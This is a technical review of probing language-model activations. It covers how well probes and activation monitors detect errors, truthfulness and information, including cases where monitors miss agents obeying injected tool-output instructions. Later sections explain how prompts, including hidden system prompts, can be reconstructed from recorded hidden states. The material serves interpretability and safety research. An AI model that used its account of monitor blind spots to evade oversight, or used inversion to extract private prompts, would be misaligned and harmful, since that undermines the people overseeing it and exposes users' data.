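Much of the disagreement disappears once the observer states the question. The strongest probe is best for finding out whether information is present, because a lower bound measured on held-out data remains valid however large the probe is. For finding out what a particular monitor could extract, the right class of probes is the monitor's own class. Hewitt and colleagues describe the choice of class as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, so the observer should make it before seeing the scores.

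### Description length

A probe's score after training doesn't measure how hard it was to extract the labels from the hidden states. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this difficulty by using the probe to compress the labels. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The description length is the number of bits needed to send all the labels, including the bits needed to convey the probe.

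In the online version, the two sides agree on a probe design and a training method, then proceed in blocks:

1. Send the first block of labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use its probabilities to encode the next block. The cost is the probe's cross-entropy on that block.
4. Repeat until all the labels have been sent, then add up the bits.

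Suppose 1,000 labels from four balanced classes are sent in blocks of 100, 100, 300 and 500. The first block takes 200 bits. For one layer, the probe's loss on the later blocks is 1.5, 1.2 and 1 bits per label, bringing the total to 1,210 bits. For another layer, the loss is 2, 1.8 and 1 bits per label, bringing the total to 1,440 bits. The probe reaches the same final loss on both layers but learns faster on the first. Without a probe, the total would be 2,000 bits.

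The variational version directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights and adds them to the bits needed to encode the labels. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that do not need to be precise.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with the large probe that had low selectivity. The lengths below are from the online version:

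| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags | Length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| First | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| Second | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

In the first row, the probe predicted random tags more accurately than real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to send. The variational version gave similar lengths and also removed units that the probe did not need. On the first layer, 55 and 35 units remained in the probe's last two stages for real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for random ones.

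The ranking of ELMo's first two layers by accuracy changed with the random seed, but their ranking by description length did not. Description length also gave consistent results across ten probe designs, although accuracy was misleading in eight of them.

Hewitt and colleagues point out that an observer using description length must still choose a probe design, and that the penalty for the probe's complexity plays a similar role to the choice of the class V. Description length also grows with the number of labels and depends on the block sizes, so lengths are comparable only when these are the same. Usable information suits an observer with plenty of labelled data, and description length suits one with little.

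### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Researchers now use several kinds of random baseline, which detect different problems.

Shuffling all the labels checks the evaluation procedure. No probe, however large, can predict random labels on new texts, so the test score should match chance. If every token from a document keeps the same shuffled label, a score above chance means documents have leaked between the training and test sets. Hewitt and Liang's random tags check the probe's capacity instead, because the tags repeat in the test set and a probe can score well by memorising them.

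Shuffling labels only among examples that share a property tests whether that property alone explains a probe's performance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a model's chain of thought would succeed when copied into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by recognising the position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing). All 50 of the main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so position alone cannot explain the results.

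Barez and colleagues take high selectivity as a sign that the hidden state actually encodes the property. But selectivity compares two sets of labels for the same network, so it cannot show whether the property came from training. Comparing the network with an untrained copy addresses that question.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a brain scan of a dead salmon. The test compares probes trained on one trained network with probes trained on 100 copies that have random weights. The p-value is (k + 1)/101, where k is the number of random copies that do at least as well as the trained network.

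They ran three tests:

- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of BERT clearly beat guessing when predicting whether a film review was positive, using 1,000 sentences. No layer was significantly better than the random copies.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers do not lack the information, since much of it is already readable from the word vectors and survives the random layers.
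- **Places.** In Pythia-160m, a small language model, the word vectors alone predicted the coordinates of places with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38. The trained layers improved on the random ones only slightly, although the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network.

For some targets, probes on an untrained network score close to chance. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained four types of probe to separate true from false statements about animals. All four had an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model had random weights. Untrained networks probably do better on sentiment because a single word such as "awful" often reveals the tone of a review, while no single word makes a statement about an animal true.

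### When the data change

Every score so far is based on the assumption that the test texts come from the same population as the training texts. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that estimates of usable information depend on this assumption. A deployed monitor may be used on different texts, and its measured score can then fall below zero. For example, if the probe gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong answer on a balanced yes-or-no question, its log loss on that case is 6.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for assigning 0.5 to each answer.

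A probe can fail on new data even when the information it was trained to find is linearly readable there. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear truth probes on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC above 0.95 on each dataset they were trained on. Some also worked on other datasets, but probes trained on sycophantic answers did not transfer to ordinary true and false statements. A probe trained on an unusual form of lying, which the paper calls expectation-inverted, had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. Reversing its answers would have given 0.72, so the hidden states still contained information along that direction, but with the opposite sign. A probe trained on all the datasets together performed well on each of them, which shows that the information was linearly readable throughout and that the narrower training data had led the other probes to the wrong direction.

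Probes may transfer more easily in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements and tested them on negated versions, such as "is not a mammal", for six topics. The probes succeeded on none of the topics for Llama-2-7B, four for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is far below what a monitor would need.

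Testing on more data of the same kind cannot reveal that a probe has learned the wrong target. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes truth probes trained on cases in which the model complies with its instructions. In such data, the truth and the prescribed answer can be perfectly correlated, so a probe that tracks either one gets the same score. The observer has to include test cases in which the two disagree, such as those in which the model is instructed to give a false answer.

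A lower score on new data can also mean that the new inputs contain less information. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several simulated studies, a task for which the floor and ceiling can be calculated exactly. The target depended on how much the studies' true effects differed, which the network had to infer. Garg then increased the share of random measurement error in the studies and trained new probes:

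| | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Share of the gap recovered | 78% | 82% |

The raw score fell by more than a third, although the network still represented about the same share of what its input could reveal.

When a probe's score falls on new texts, an observer should therefore train a second probe on the new data and, if possible, estimate the new ceiling. If the second probe does well, the information is still extractable and only the old probe has failed. If both probes do badly and the ceiling has not moved, the network represents the target in a less accessible form on the new texts. If the ceiling has fallen as well, at least part of the drop in score comes from the texts.

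## Whether activations reveal more than the output does

A high probe score justifies recording activations only if the probe provides information about mistakes that the model's output does not. A model that is about to make a mistake often spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, which anyone with the output probabilities can see without a probe. The observer therefore has to measure what the hidden states add beyond the output.

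### Conditional probing

Hewitt and colleagues explain why the obvious way to measure what hidden states add to a baseline, such as the output probabilities, can miss information. This method trains one probe on the hidden states and another on the baseline, then subtracts the baseline's score. Suppose the target is the result of two fair coin tosses, A and B, and the baseline reveals only A while the hidden state reveals only B. Each probe scores 1 bit, so the difference is zero, although the hidden state supplies the 1 bit that the baseline lacks.

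Their alternative, conditional probing, gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe reads B and the hidden state h, and the other reads B with zeros in place of the hidden state. The difference between their cross-entropies estimates the conditional usable information about the target Y:

I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

In the coin example, the baseline leaves 1 bit of uncertainty and the hidden state removes it, so the result is 1 bit.

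Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing on ELMo, with its word vectors as the baseline. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech in the first layer and 0.16 in the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent loss between the two layers was therefore information that the word vectors already supplied. In RoBERTa, too, the part-of-speech information that the word vectors lack lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction had suggested.

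How much activations add depends on what the baseline includes. In the toy network from the first section, unit b gives an observer who sees only the output 0.5 more bits of information about whether both inputs are 1, but it adds nothing if the observer also sees the inputs.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the general rule that if O is everything the observer can see and the activations A are a fixed function of O, then I(Y; A | O) = 0. Activations can add Shannon information only if the network received something the observer did not, such as a hidden system prompt. Otherwise they can only make information easier to extract, as the toy network's hidden layer does for a linear probe. A weak baseline predictor can therefore make activations look more valuable than they are.

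### Carmichael's test

Carmichael's April 2026 study tested whether hidden states warn of errors that a model's confidence does not reveal. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on Wikipedia text and record one layer's hidden state at each token. The standard amount was 350 tokens per unit in the layer, or about 270,000 tokens for the smallest GPT-2.
2. Calculate the loss at each token, which is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.
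3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the loss from the model's highest next-token probability and the length of the hidden state vector. Label the token 1 if its actual loss is above the prediction, and 0 otherwise.
4. Train a linear probe to predict these labels from the hidden state.
5. On separate text, calculate the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the loss, after removing what the two controls in step 3 explain.

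For example, suppose the regression predicts a loss of 0.4 nats because the model is confident, but the model gives the actual next token a probability of only 0.05. The loss is 3 nats, so the label is 1.

Step 5 produces a partial correlation. With a single control z, the partial correlation between x and y is

(r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

If the probe's scores correlate at 0.5 with the loss, and both correlate at 0.6 with the model's uncertainty, the partial correlation between the scores and the loss, controlling for uncertainty, is (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22.

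Carmichael also added a stricter control. A small neural network predicts the errors from the last layer's hidden state, which the model uses to calculate its output probabilities, and the network's predictions serve as the control. Any remaining correlation comes from information that the probe extracted from an earlier layer and this network did not extract from the last one.

In the smallest GPT-2, the raw correlation was 0.514. The two confidence controls reduced it to 0.289, and the last-layer control reduced it to 0.140. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.014 on average, so the remaining correlation was not an artefact of probe training. Across 14 models, the confidence controls removed an average of 60.3% of the raw correlation (range 43.8% to 75.8%). These percentages are reductions in the correlation coefficient, not shares of information. At a partial correlation of 0.289,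 the probe explains about 8% of the rank variance left after the controls.

### Differences between models

The most controlled comparison uses Pythia, a set of models trained on the same data by nearly the same method.

| Pythia model | Layers | Attention heads per layer | After confidence controls | After last-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
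| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicates removed from data | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three models with 24 layers and 16 heads score far below the rest at every layer. More flexible probes did not close the gap. On test text, a nonlinear probe raised the 1.4B model's correlation from 0.129 to 0.172. Fitting the regression in step 3 on separate documents left the 1B model at 0.263 and the 1.4B model at 0.139.

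Carmichael then followed two models with the same width through training. The values below are after the confidence controls:

| Training step | Pythia 1B | Pythia 1.4B |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.315 | 0.297 |
| 1,000 | 0.303 | 0.314 |
| 16,000 | 0.134 | 0.123 |
| 32,000 | 0.252 | 0.113 |
| 64,000 | 0.257 | 0.214 |
| 128,000 | 0.206 | 0.125 |
| 143,000 (final) | 0.246 | 0.106 |

The larger model predicted text slightly better at the end, so better predictions did not make errors more readable. Carmichael concludes that both networks can represent the information and that training erases it in one of them.

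Similar gaps appear between model families. At 3 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.263 and Llama 3.2 scored 0.091, and every Qwen probe scored higher than every Llama probe, whatever their random starting points. Llama 3.2 1B scored 0.286, but Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.093.

### How far the results go

The study's title attributes observability to architecture, but the evidence is limited. No other Pythia size has 24 layers or 16 heads, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of depth from that of head count. Architecture alone also does not explain the scores, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, heads and units per layer but scored 0.313 and 0.093. Carmichael attributes this gap to differences in training. The comparisons between families are observational, because the models also differ in data and training method. For example, Meta used distillation from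 larger models to train the smaller Llamas.

Carmichael's significance test for the eight Pythia sizes gives p = 0.036, the 1-in-28 chance that a randomly chosen pair would have the two lowest scores. But a second pair, the 2.8B and 6.9B models, also shares a configuration, with 32 layers and 32 heads each. If a researcher noticed the shared configuration only after seeing the scores, the relevant chance is 2 in 28, or 7%. The extra run on deduplicated data strengthens the case.

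The training curves are less clear-cut than the final scores. Carmichael counts a score of at least 0.21 as healthy. By that standard, the 1.4B model was healthy at step 64,000, and the 1B model fell just short at step 128,000. Whether a model counts as healthy therefore depends partly on when training stopped. Repeated training runs of each model would show how much of the change in score is due to chance.

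The confidence controls also leave out part of what the output reveals. Suppose a model gives its top token a probability of 0.5. If the other half goes to one alternative, the expected loss of a well-calibrated model is 0.69 nats. If the other half spreads evenly over 1,000 tokens, the expected loss is 4.15 nats. The highest probability is the same in both cases, but the entropy of the output differs, and an observer with all the output probabilities can calculate it without a probe. Adding entropy as a control changed the results considerably:

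| Controls | GPT-2 124M | Qwen 2.5 7B | Pythia 410M |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 | 0.175 |
| Highest probability and vector length | 0.289 | 0.240 | 0.107 |
| The same, plus output entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 | 0.035 |

For Qwen 2.5 7B, controlling for entropy lowered the correlation to 0.103, while controlling for the last layer lowered it only to 0.137. The last layer's hidden state determines the entropy, so the network that read the last layer probably missed some information that is available in the output. Making that network wider did not help. The correlation left after the last-layer control is therefore an upper estimate of what only the earlier layers reveal.

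A low score can also mean that the probe had too little data or the wrong data. With Qwen 2.5 0.5B, whose layers have 896 units, the score stayed at about 0.15 for up to 450 tokens per unit, then rose to 0.215 at 600 and 0.248 at 1,000. A shortage of data does not obviously explain the low Llama scores, since those probes had over a million tokens each. Text quality also mattered. With Qwen 2.5 7B, a probe trained on Wikipedia text scored 0.191 on general web text, but one trained on the web text scored −0.029.

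The probe's practical gain was small. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, then measured the share of errors that the probe flagged and the model's confidence did not. When each monitor flagged 20% of tokens on GPT-2, this share was 14.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points more than the 13.0% expected from flagging tokens at random. Random flagging does this well because confidence misses many errors. If 88% of its flags are correct, confidence catches 35% of all errors, and a random fifth of the other 65% is 13%. At a 10% flag rate, the probe's advantage over random flagging was 2.7 points.

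The catch rate also varied much less between models than the correlation did. At the 20% flag rate, the catch rate was 12.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and 13.0% for Qwen 2.5 7B, although Qwen's correlation was nearly three times as high.

Carmichael tried the Wikipedia probes on three question-answering tests with three chat models. In seven of the nine combinations, the probes caught 10.9% to 13.4% of the errors that confidence missed. Carmichael did not calculate the random figure for these tests, so the results do not establish an advantage. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the probes could barely separate confident false answers from other answers, with AUROCs of 0.499, 0.556 and 0.568. A model that has learned a popular falsehood may process it much as it processes a fact.

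All of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. Carmichael leaves open whether the pattern holds for frontier models.

### Comparisons for other targets

Other 2026 studies compare probes with output signals, although their targets and protocols differ from Carmichael's. Most find that a good output signal performs nearly as well as the probe.

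- *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) predicts whether a model's code is correct. For DiffuCoder, a 7-billion-parameter coding model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and output entropy had 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the probe lost to the probability of the completed code, by 0.677 to 0.703.
- *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) predicts which physics problems expose a model's reliance on shortcuts. Adding hidden states to all the other predictors raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to 0.137.
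- *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measures the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A nonlinear probe had the smallest gap, at 0.125, but after recalibration the output signals generally did better.

The hidden state has a clearer advantage when the observer sees only the answer. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) asked models whether one thing causes another and compared a linear probe with the yes-or-no answer from the same run. The hidden states encoded the direction of causation even when the answers did not express it. However, an answer is only one token, and the probabilities of "yes" and "no" might have revealed some of what the probe found.

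Baselines other than output probabilities are also worth including. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that the length of a model's reasoning, the form of its answer and the difficulty of the problem all help predict whether the answer is right. It compares probes with a classifier that uses eleven features of the text, including how often the model checks its work or backtracks.

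Even a real gain in ranking may not make a probe useful as an alarm. In one of Gao's tests, a probe predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.922, but with its threshold set to allow false alarms in 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Repeated checks make the threshold harder to set, because ten independent checks with a 5% false-alarm rate each give a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

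### Removing information to test whether the network uses it

A probe that beats every output signal still shows only what an observer can extract. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers remove it from the hidden state, let the network continue and see whether its behaviour changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT:

1. Train a linear probe for a property, such as part of speech. For a yes-or-no property, the probe's weights define one direction in the hidden state. Scale it to length 1 and call it w.
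2. Remove that direction by replacing h with h − (h · w)w.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its direction too. Repeat until no linear probe does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.
5. Compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

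BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%, because in this experiment it could see the words it was predicting.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
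| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes found phrase boundaries with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing, yet removing this information from the activations did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use the information in earlier layers. When they hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase endings lowered prediction accuracy by 1.5 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. The correlation between how accurately a probe found a property and how important that property was to word prediction was 0.085, although six properties are too few to estimate it well.

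The removal method was too destructive for some properties. For grammatical relations, it removed 738 directions from hidden states of only 768 units, which would damage almost any computation. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment and found that removing random directions did more harm than removing the grammatical ones.

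They then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, the line between that class's average hidden state and the average of the others. LEACE provably removes all linear information about the property. Word prediction fell to 79.5% with mean projection and 86.8% with LEACE, while random removals left it at about 94%. BERT does seem to use grammatical relations, but the effect is 7 to 15 points rather than the original 87.

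Removing too little is just as misleading. Many researchers delete only the direction that their probe found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this does not remove the information. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as the pair (y, y), and the probe reads the left-hand copy. Deleting that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the other one. If the network uses the left-hand copy, its accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If it uses the right-hand copy, its accuracy does not change, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the network does not use y.

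Jiang tested small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. After Jiang deleted one direction, retrained probes recovered almost all of their accuracy, and on two of the tasks the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy above chance. When Jiang deleted up to 100 directions, found by the same repeated procedure as in BERT, the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network. They lost at most 3.9% when the same number of random directions was deleted. The networks therefore needed information that had looked unused after a single deletion.

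One run of a Mamba network was an exception. After removing 23 directions, a new probe was only 51.4% accurate, where guessing gives 50%, but the network still solved the task, so it did not need the information in linear form at that layer.

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that a probe could read task variables, such as constraints in a Sudoku puzzle, from a network's internal states, but that deleting the probe's directions did about as much damage as deleting random ones. Jiang argues that for this to show the network didn't use the variables, a probe retrained after the deletion must fail to find them. Jiang's own tests are also limited, because information that no linear probe can read may survive the removal. In larger pretrained models, probe accuracy fell to chance in only four of 16 combinations before the procedure ran out of directions to remove.

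A probe can work best at one layer while its direction matters most at another. In Pythia-160M, Jiang's probe for the nesting depth of brackets was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

### Probes and networks can read different features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary of 16,384. They ranked these directions, called features, by how closely each aligns with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in it affect the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

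Deleting features from both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers deleted. Deleting features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and deleting random features changed 1%. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. In one test, 86 answers switched from "True" to "False" and only four switched the other way, so the deletion pushed the model towards answering "False" rather than making it more honest.

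Researchers often copy part of a hidden state from one run into another, a method called activation patching. Barez and colleagues describe it as a test of whether the information is sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing that information tests whether it matters. However, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) shows that patching can have the intended effect without revealing how the model normally works.

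Suppose a network has two units, p and q. Unit p contains the property but does not affect the output, while unit q affects the output but is always 0 in normal use. The state (p, q) is (1, 0) in one run and (0, 0) in another. If a researcher patches the diagonal direction, which mixes the two units equally, from the first run into the second, the second run's state becomes (0.5, 0.5). The output changes because unit q is now active, as if the network normally used the property.

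### Why a recording cannot replace an intervention

Jiang's pair (y, y) also shows that no recording, however large, can settle the question in general. Suppose two networks both store y twice, but one copies its output from the left-hand number and the other from the right-hand number. Their hidden states and outputs are the same for every input, so every entropy, mutual information estimate and probe score is also the same. Setting the left-hand number to zero would distinguish them, but few outside observers have permission to change hidden states.

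Recordings can give hints if the two numbers sometimes disagree, because the output in those cases shows which one the network used. An observer who can choose inputs may be able to find such cases, if any exist. A recording can also rule out some uses, because no later layer can treat two inputs differently if they produce exactly the same complete hidden state.

Chughtai and Bushnaq, in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, extend the problem to methods that look for structure in activations without a chosen target, such as sparse autoencoders. They argue that these methods tend to find features of the activations, which describe the statistical patterns in the recorded numbers, rather than features of the model, which its own computations rely on. They give four examples:

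- **Patterns from the data.** Suppose a network receives two numbers that always lie on a complicated curve, but processes them as if they were unrelated. The curve appears in the activations, although the network makes no use of it.
- **The wrong level of detail.** An autoencoder might divide a curve into 500 short segments, while later layers use 100 directions that follow some parts of it closely and others roughly.
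- **The wrong combination.** A network might represent colour and shape separately. Given red and blue squares and circles, an autoencoder that favours few active features would learn four features, such as "red circle", because each object then needs one feature instead of two.
- **By-products of calculation.** A layer might approximate x² with ten ReLU units. Later layers read only one weighted sum of the ten. The other nine independent directions are by-products, and nothing in that layer's activations marks them as unused.

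The x² example is easy to resolve with the weights, because the layer's outgoing weights identify the sum. Chughtai and Bushnaq argue that it becomes much harder when a layer of 40,000 units performs 80,000 such calculations in overlapping groups. They suggest combining activations or gradients from several layers, or breaking down the weights directly. Recordings from several layers would give an outside observer some of this information, but the pair (y, y) shows they would not always be enough.

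The argument is weaker against a probe with a fixed target. A probe for French can work well on texts like its training data, whether or not the network uses the direction the probe reads. Chughtai and Bushnaq warn that even a monitor can mislead if its features have no clear causal link to the model's computation. In the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, one of them agreed that the post does not contain a conclusive argument. A reader objected to relying on weights alone, arguing that someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still cannot judge its safety without knowing what A and B are.

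## Recovering the input from activations

Reconstructing the input from recorded activations proves that they contain the input's information, but a recording cannot show which information the network uses. An observer can often reconstruct a language model's input exactly, even from deep layers.

### Different prompts produce different hidden states

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that a standard transformer language model almost surely gives every prompt its own hidden state at the last token. Mathematicians call a function injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 over the random choice of initial weights. The theorem makes these assumptions:

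- The vocabulary and the maximum prompt length are finite.
- Every component is real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. The activation functions tanh and GELU qualify, but ReLU does not.
- The initial weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training consists of a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

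A single unit shows how ReLU can give different inputs the same activation. Suppose the unit computes f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), so the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give f(w₁) and f(w₂). If f is tanh, these are equal only when w₁ = w₂. Such pairs form a line in the plane of all possible weights, and a line has no area, so random weights have zero probability of landing on it. If f is ReLU, both results are zero whenever both weights are negative, which covers a quarter of the plane.

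The proof extends this idea to a whole transformer:

1. Take two different prompts and write the squared distance between their last-token hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic because all its parts are.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. Finding one choice of weights that separates the prompts rules out the first case.
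3. If the prompts differ in their last token or their length, choose weights that simply pass on the last token and its position. If they differ earlier, set an attention head to copy the first differing token to the last position.
4. Random initial weights therefore separate any given pair of prompts with probability 1. Since there are finitely many pairs, they separate all of them with probability 1.
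5. A gradient descent step can stretch and bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region with volume into one without. The trained weights therefore still have a continuous distribution and still avoid collisions.

In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, Von Strauss (2025) applies the same argument to the last-token hidden state at every layer, and warns that step 5 may fail if training clips gradients or uses low-precision updates. Computers also store weights with limited precision, so the theorem describes an idealised network, and real models still need testing.

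Nikolaou and colleagues ran 100,000 prompts through several models and compared the last-token hidden states of all 5 billion pairs. No pair was within 10⁻⁶ at any layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest hidden states, appended each vocabulary token in turn, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs. Both tests cover a tiny fraction of possible prompts, but the second used prompts for which collisions seemed most likely.

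### SIPIT on a three-token vocabulary

The theorem guarantees that only one prompt fits a hidden state, but not that anyone can find it. GPT-2 has about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token prompts, far too many to try. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, recovers the prompt one token at a time. It can do this because the hidden state at each position depends only on the token there and the ones before it.

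Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and each hidden state has two units. The recording contains (0.2, 0.9) at the first position and (0.7, 0.3) at the second. The observer tries candidates until one reproduces each recorded state:

| Prompt tried | Computed state at its last token | Recorded state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| c | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.9) | No match |
| a | (0.2, 0.9) | (0.2, 0.9) | The first token is a |
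| a a | (0.1, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.3) | No match |
| a c | (0.4, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.3) | No match |
| a b | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.3) | The second token is b |

Each position takes at most three attempts, so recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most 60, even though there are about 3.5 billion possible prompts of that length. For GPT-2, the maximum for a 20-token prompt is about a million. SIPIT usually needs far fewer attempts because it uses gradients to decide which token to try next.

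In a test on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's hidden states in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also recovered everything but took 3,890 seconds. An older gradient-based method, HardPrompts, recovered none of the prompts.

SIPIT needs the hidden states at every position of one layer and a way to get the hidden states that candidate tokens would produce. An observer with the weights can compute the candidates' hidden states directly. An observer without the weights can still run the random-order version through an interface that returns hidden states for chosen inputs, using about 25,000 queries per GPT-2 token. An observer who has only a fixed log cannot run SIPIT.

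If the recording includes the positions of a hidden system prompt, SIPIT can recover that prompt too. If the recording starts after the system prompt, SIPIT cannot take its first step, because the observer does not know the text that came before.

### What complete information implies

The theorem implies that, for a fixed set of prompts, the mutual information between the prompt and the hidden state is at its maximum at every layer, as in the first section's example of 10,000 texts. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that the hidden state still contains the information when a probe or an inversion method fails. The informative measurements are therefore how much computation recovery takes and how much noise it tolerates.

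### The cost of recovery

*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) studies a slower, gradient-based method on GPT-2 Small. For each position, the method starts with an arbitrary vector in place of the unknown token and adjusts it until the model produces the recorded last-layer hidden state. It then tests the real tokens whose vectors are closest to the result.

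The method recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly with 1,000 adjustment steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5% with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped, since 2,000 steps with 2,000 candidates recovered about 84%. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt at 0.65 seconds per token, while the more accurate version of their method recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

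Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "of" and commas, whose vectors lie close together. The method recovered names, technical terms and digits much more reliably, so the most sensitive parts of a text may be the easiest to recover.

An observer can check the recovered tokens without seeing the original text by running them through the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the recorded ones. If the tokens are correct, the two match almost perfectly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps and keeps growing, and by the end of the prompt the total error is about ten orders of magnitude larger than it would be with the correct tokens.

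In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) study split inference, in which a user's device runs the first few layers and sends the hidden states to a server that runs the rest. Their method recovers all the tokens at once by adjusting the vectors for the whole prompt together, then replacing each with the nearest real token. On models with up to 30 billion parameters and prompts averaging 36 or 112 tokens, it recovered between 92% and nearly 100% of the tokens. They calculate that its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, while SIPIT's grows with the cube. The comparison assumes that SIPIT processes the whole prefix again for each candidate, which storing intermediate results would largely avoid.

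Recovery is much harder from the last token's hidden state alone, although by the theorem this state identifies the whole prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for this case to future work. Other researchers have trained decoders, which need many pairs of texts and hidden states but not the model's weights.

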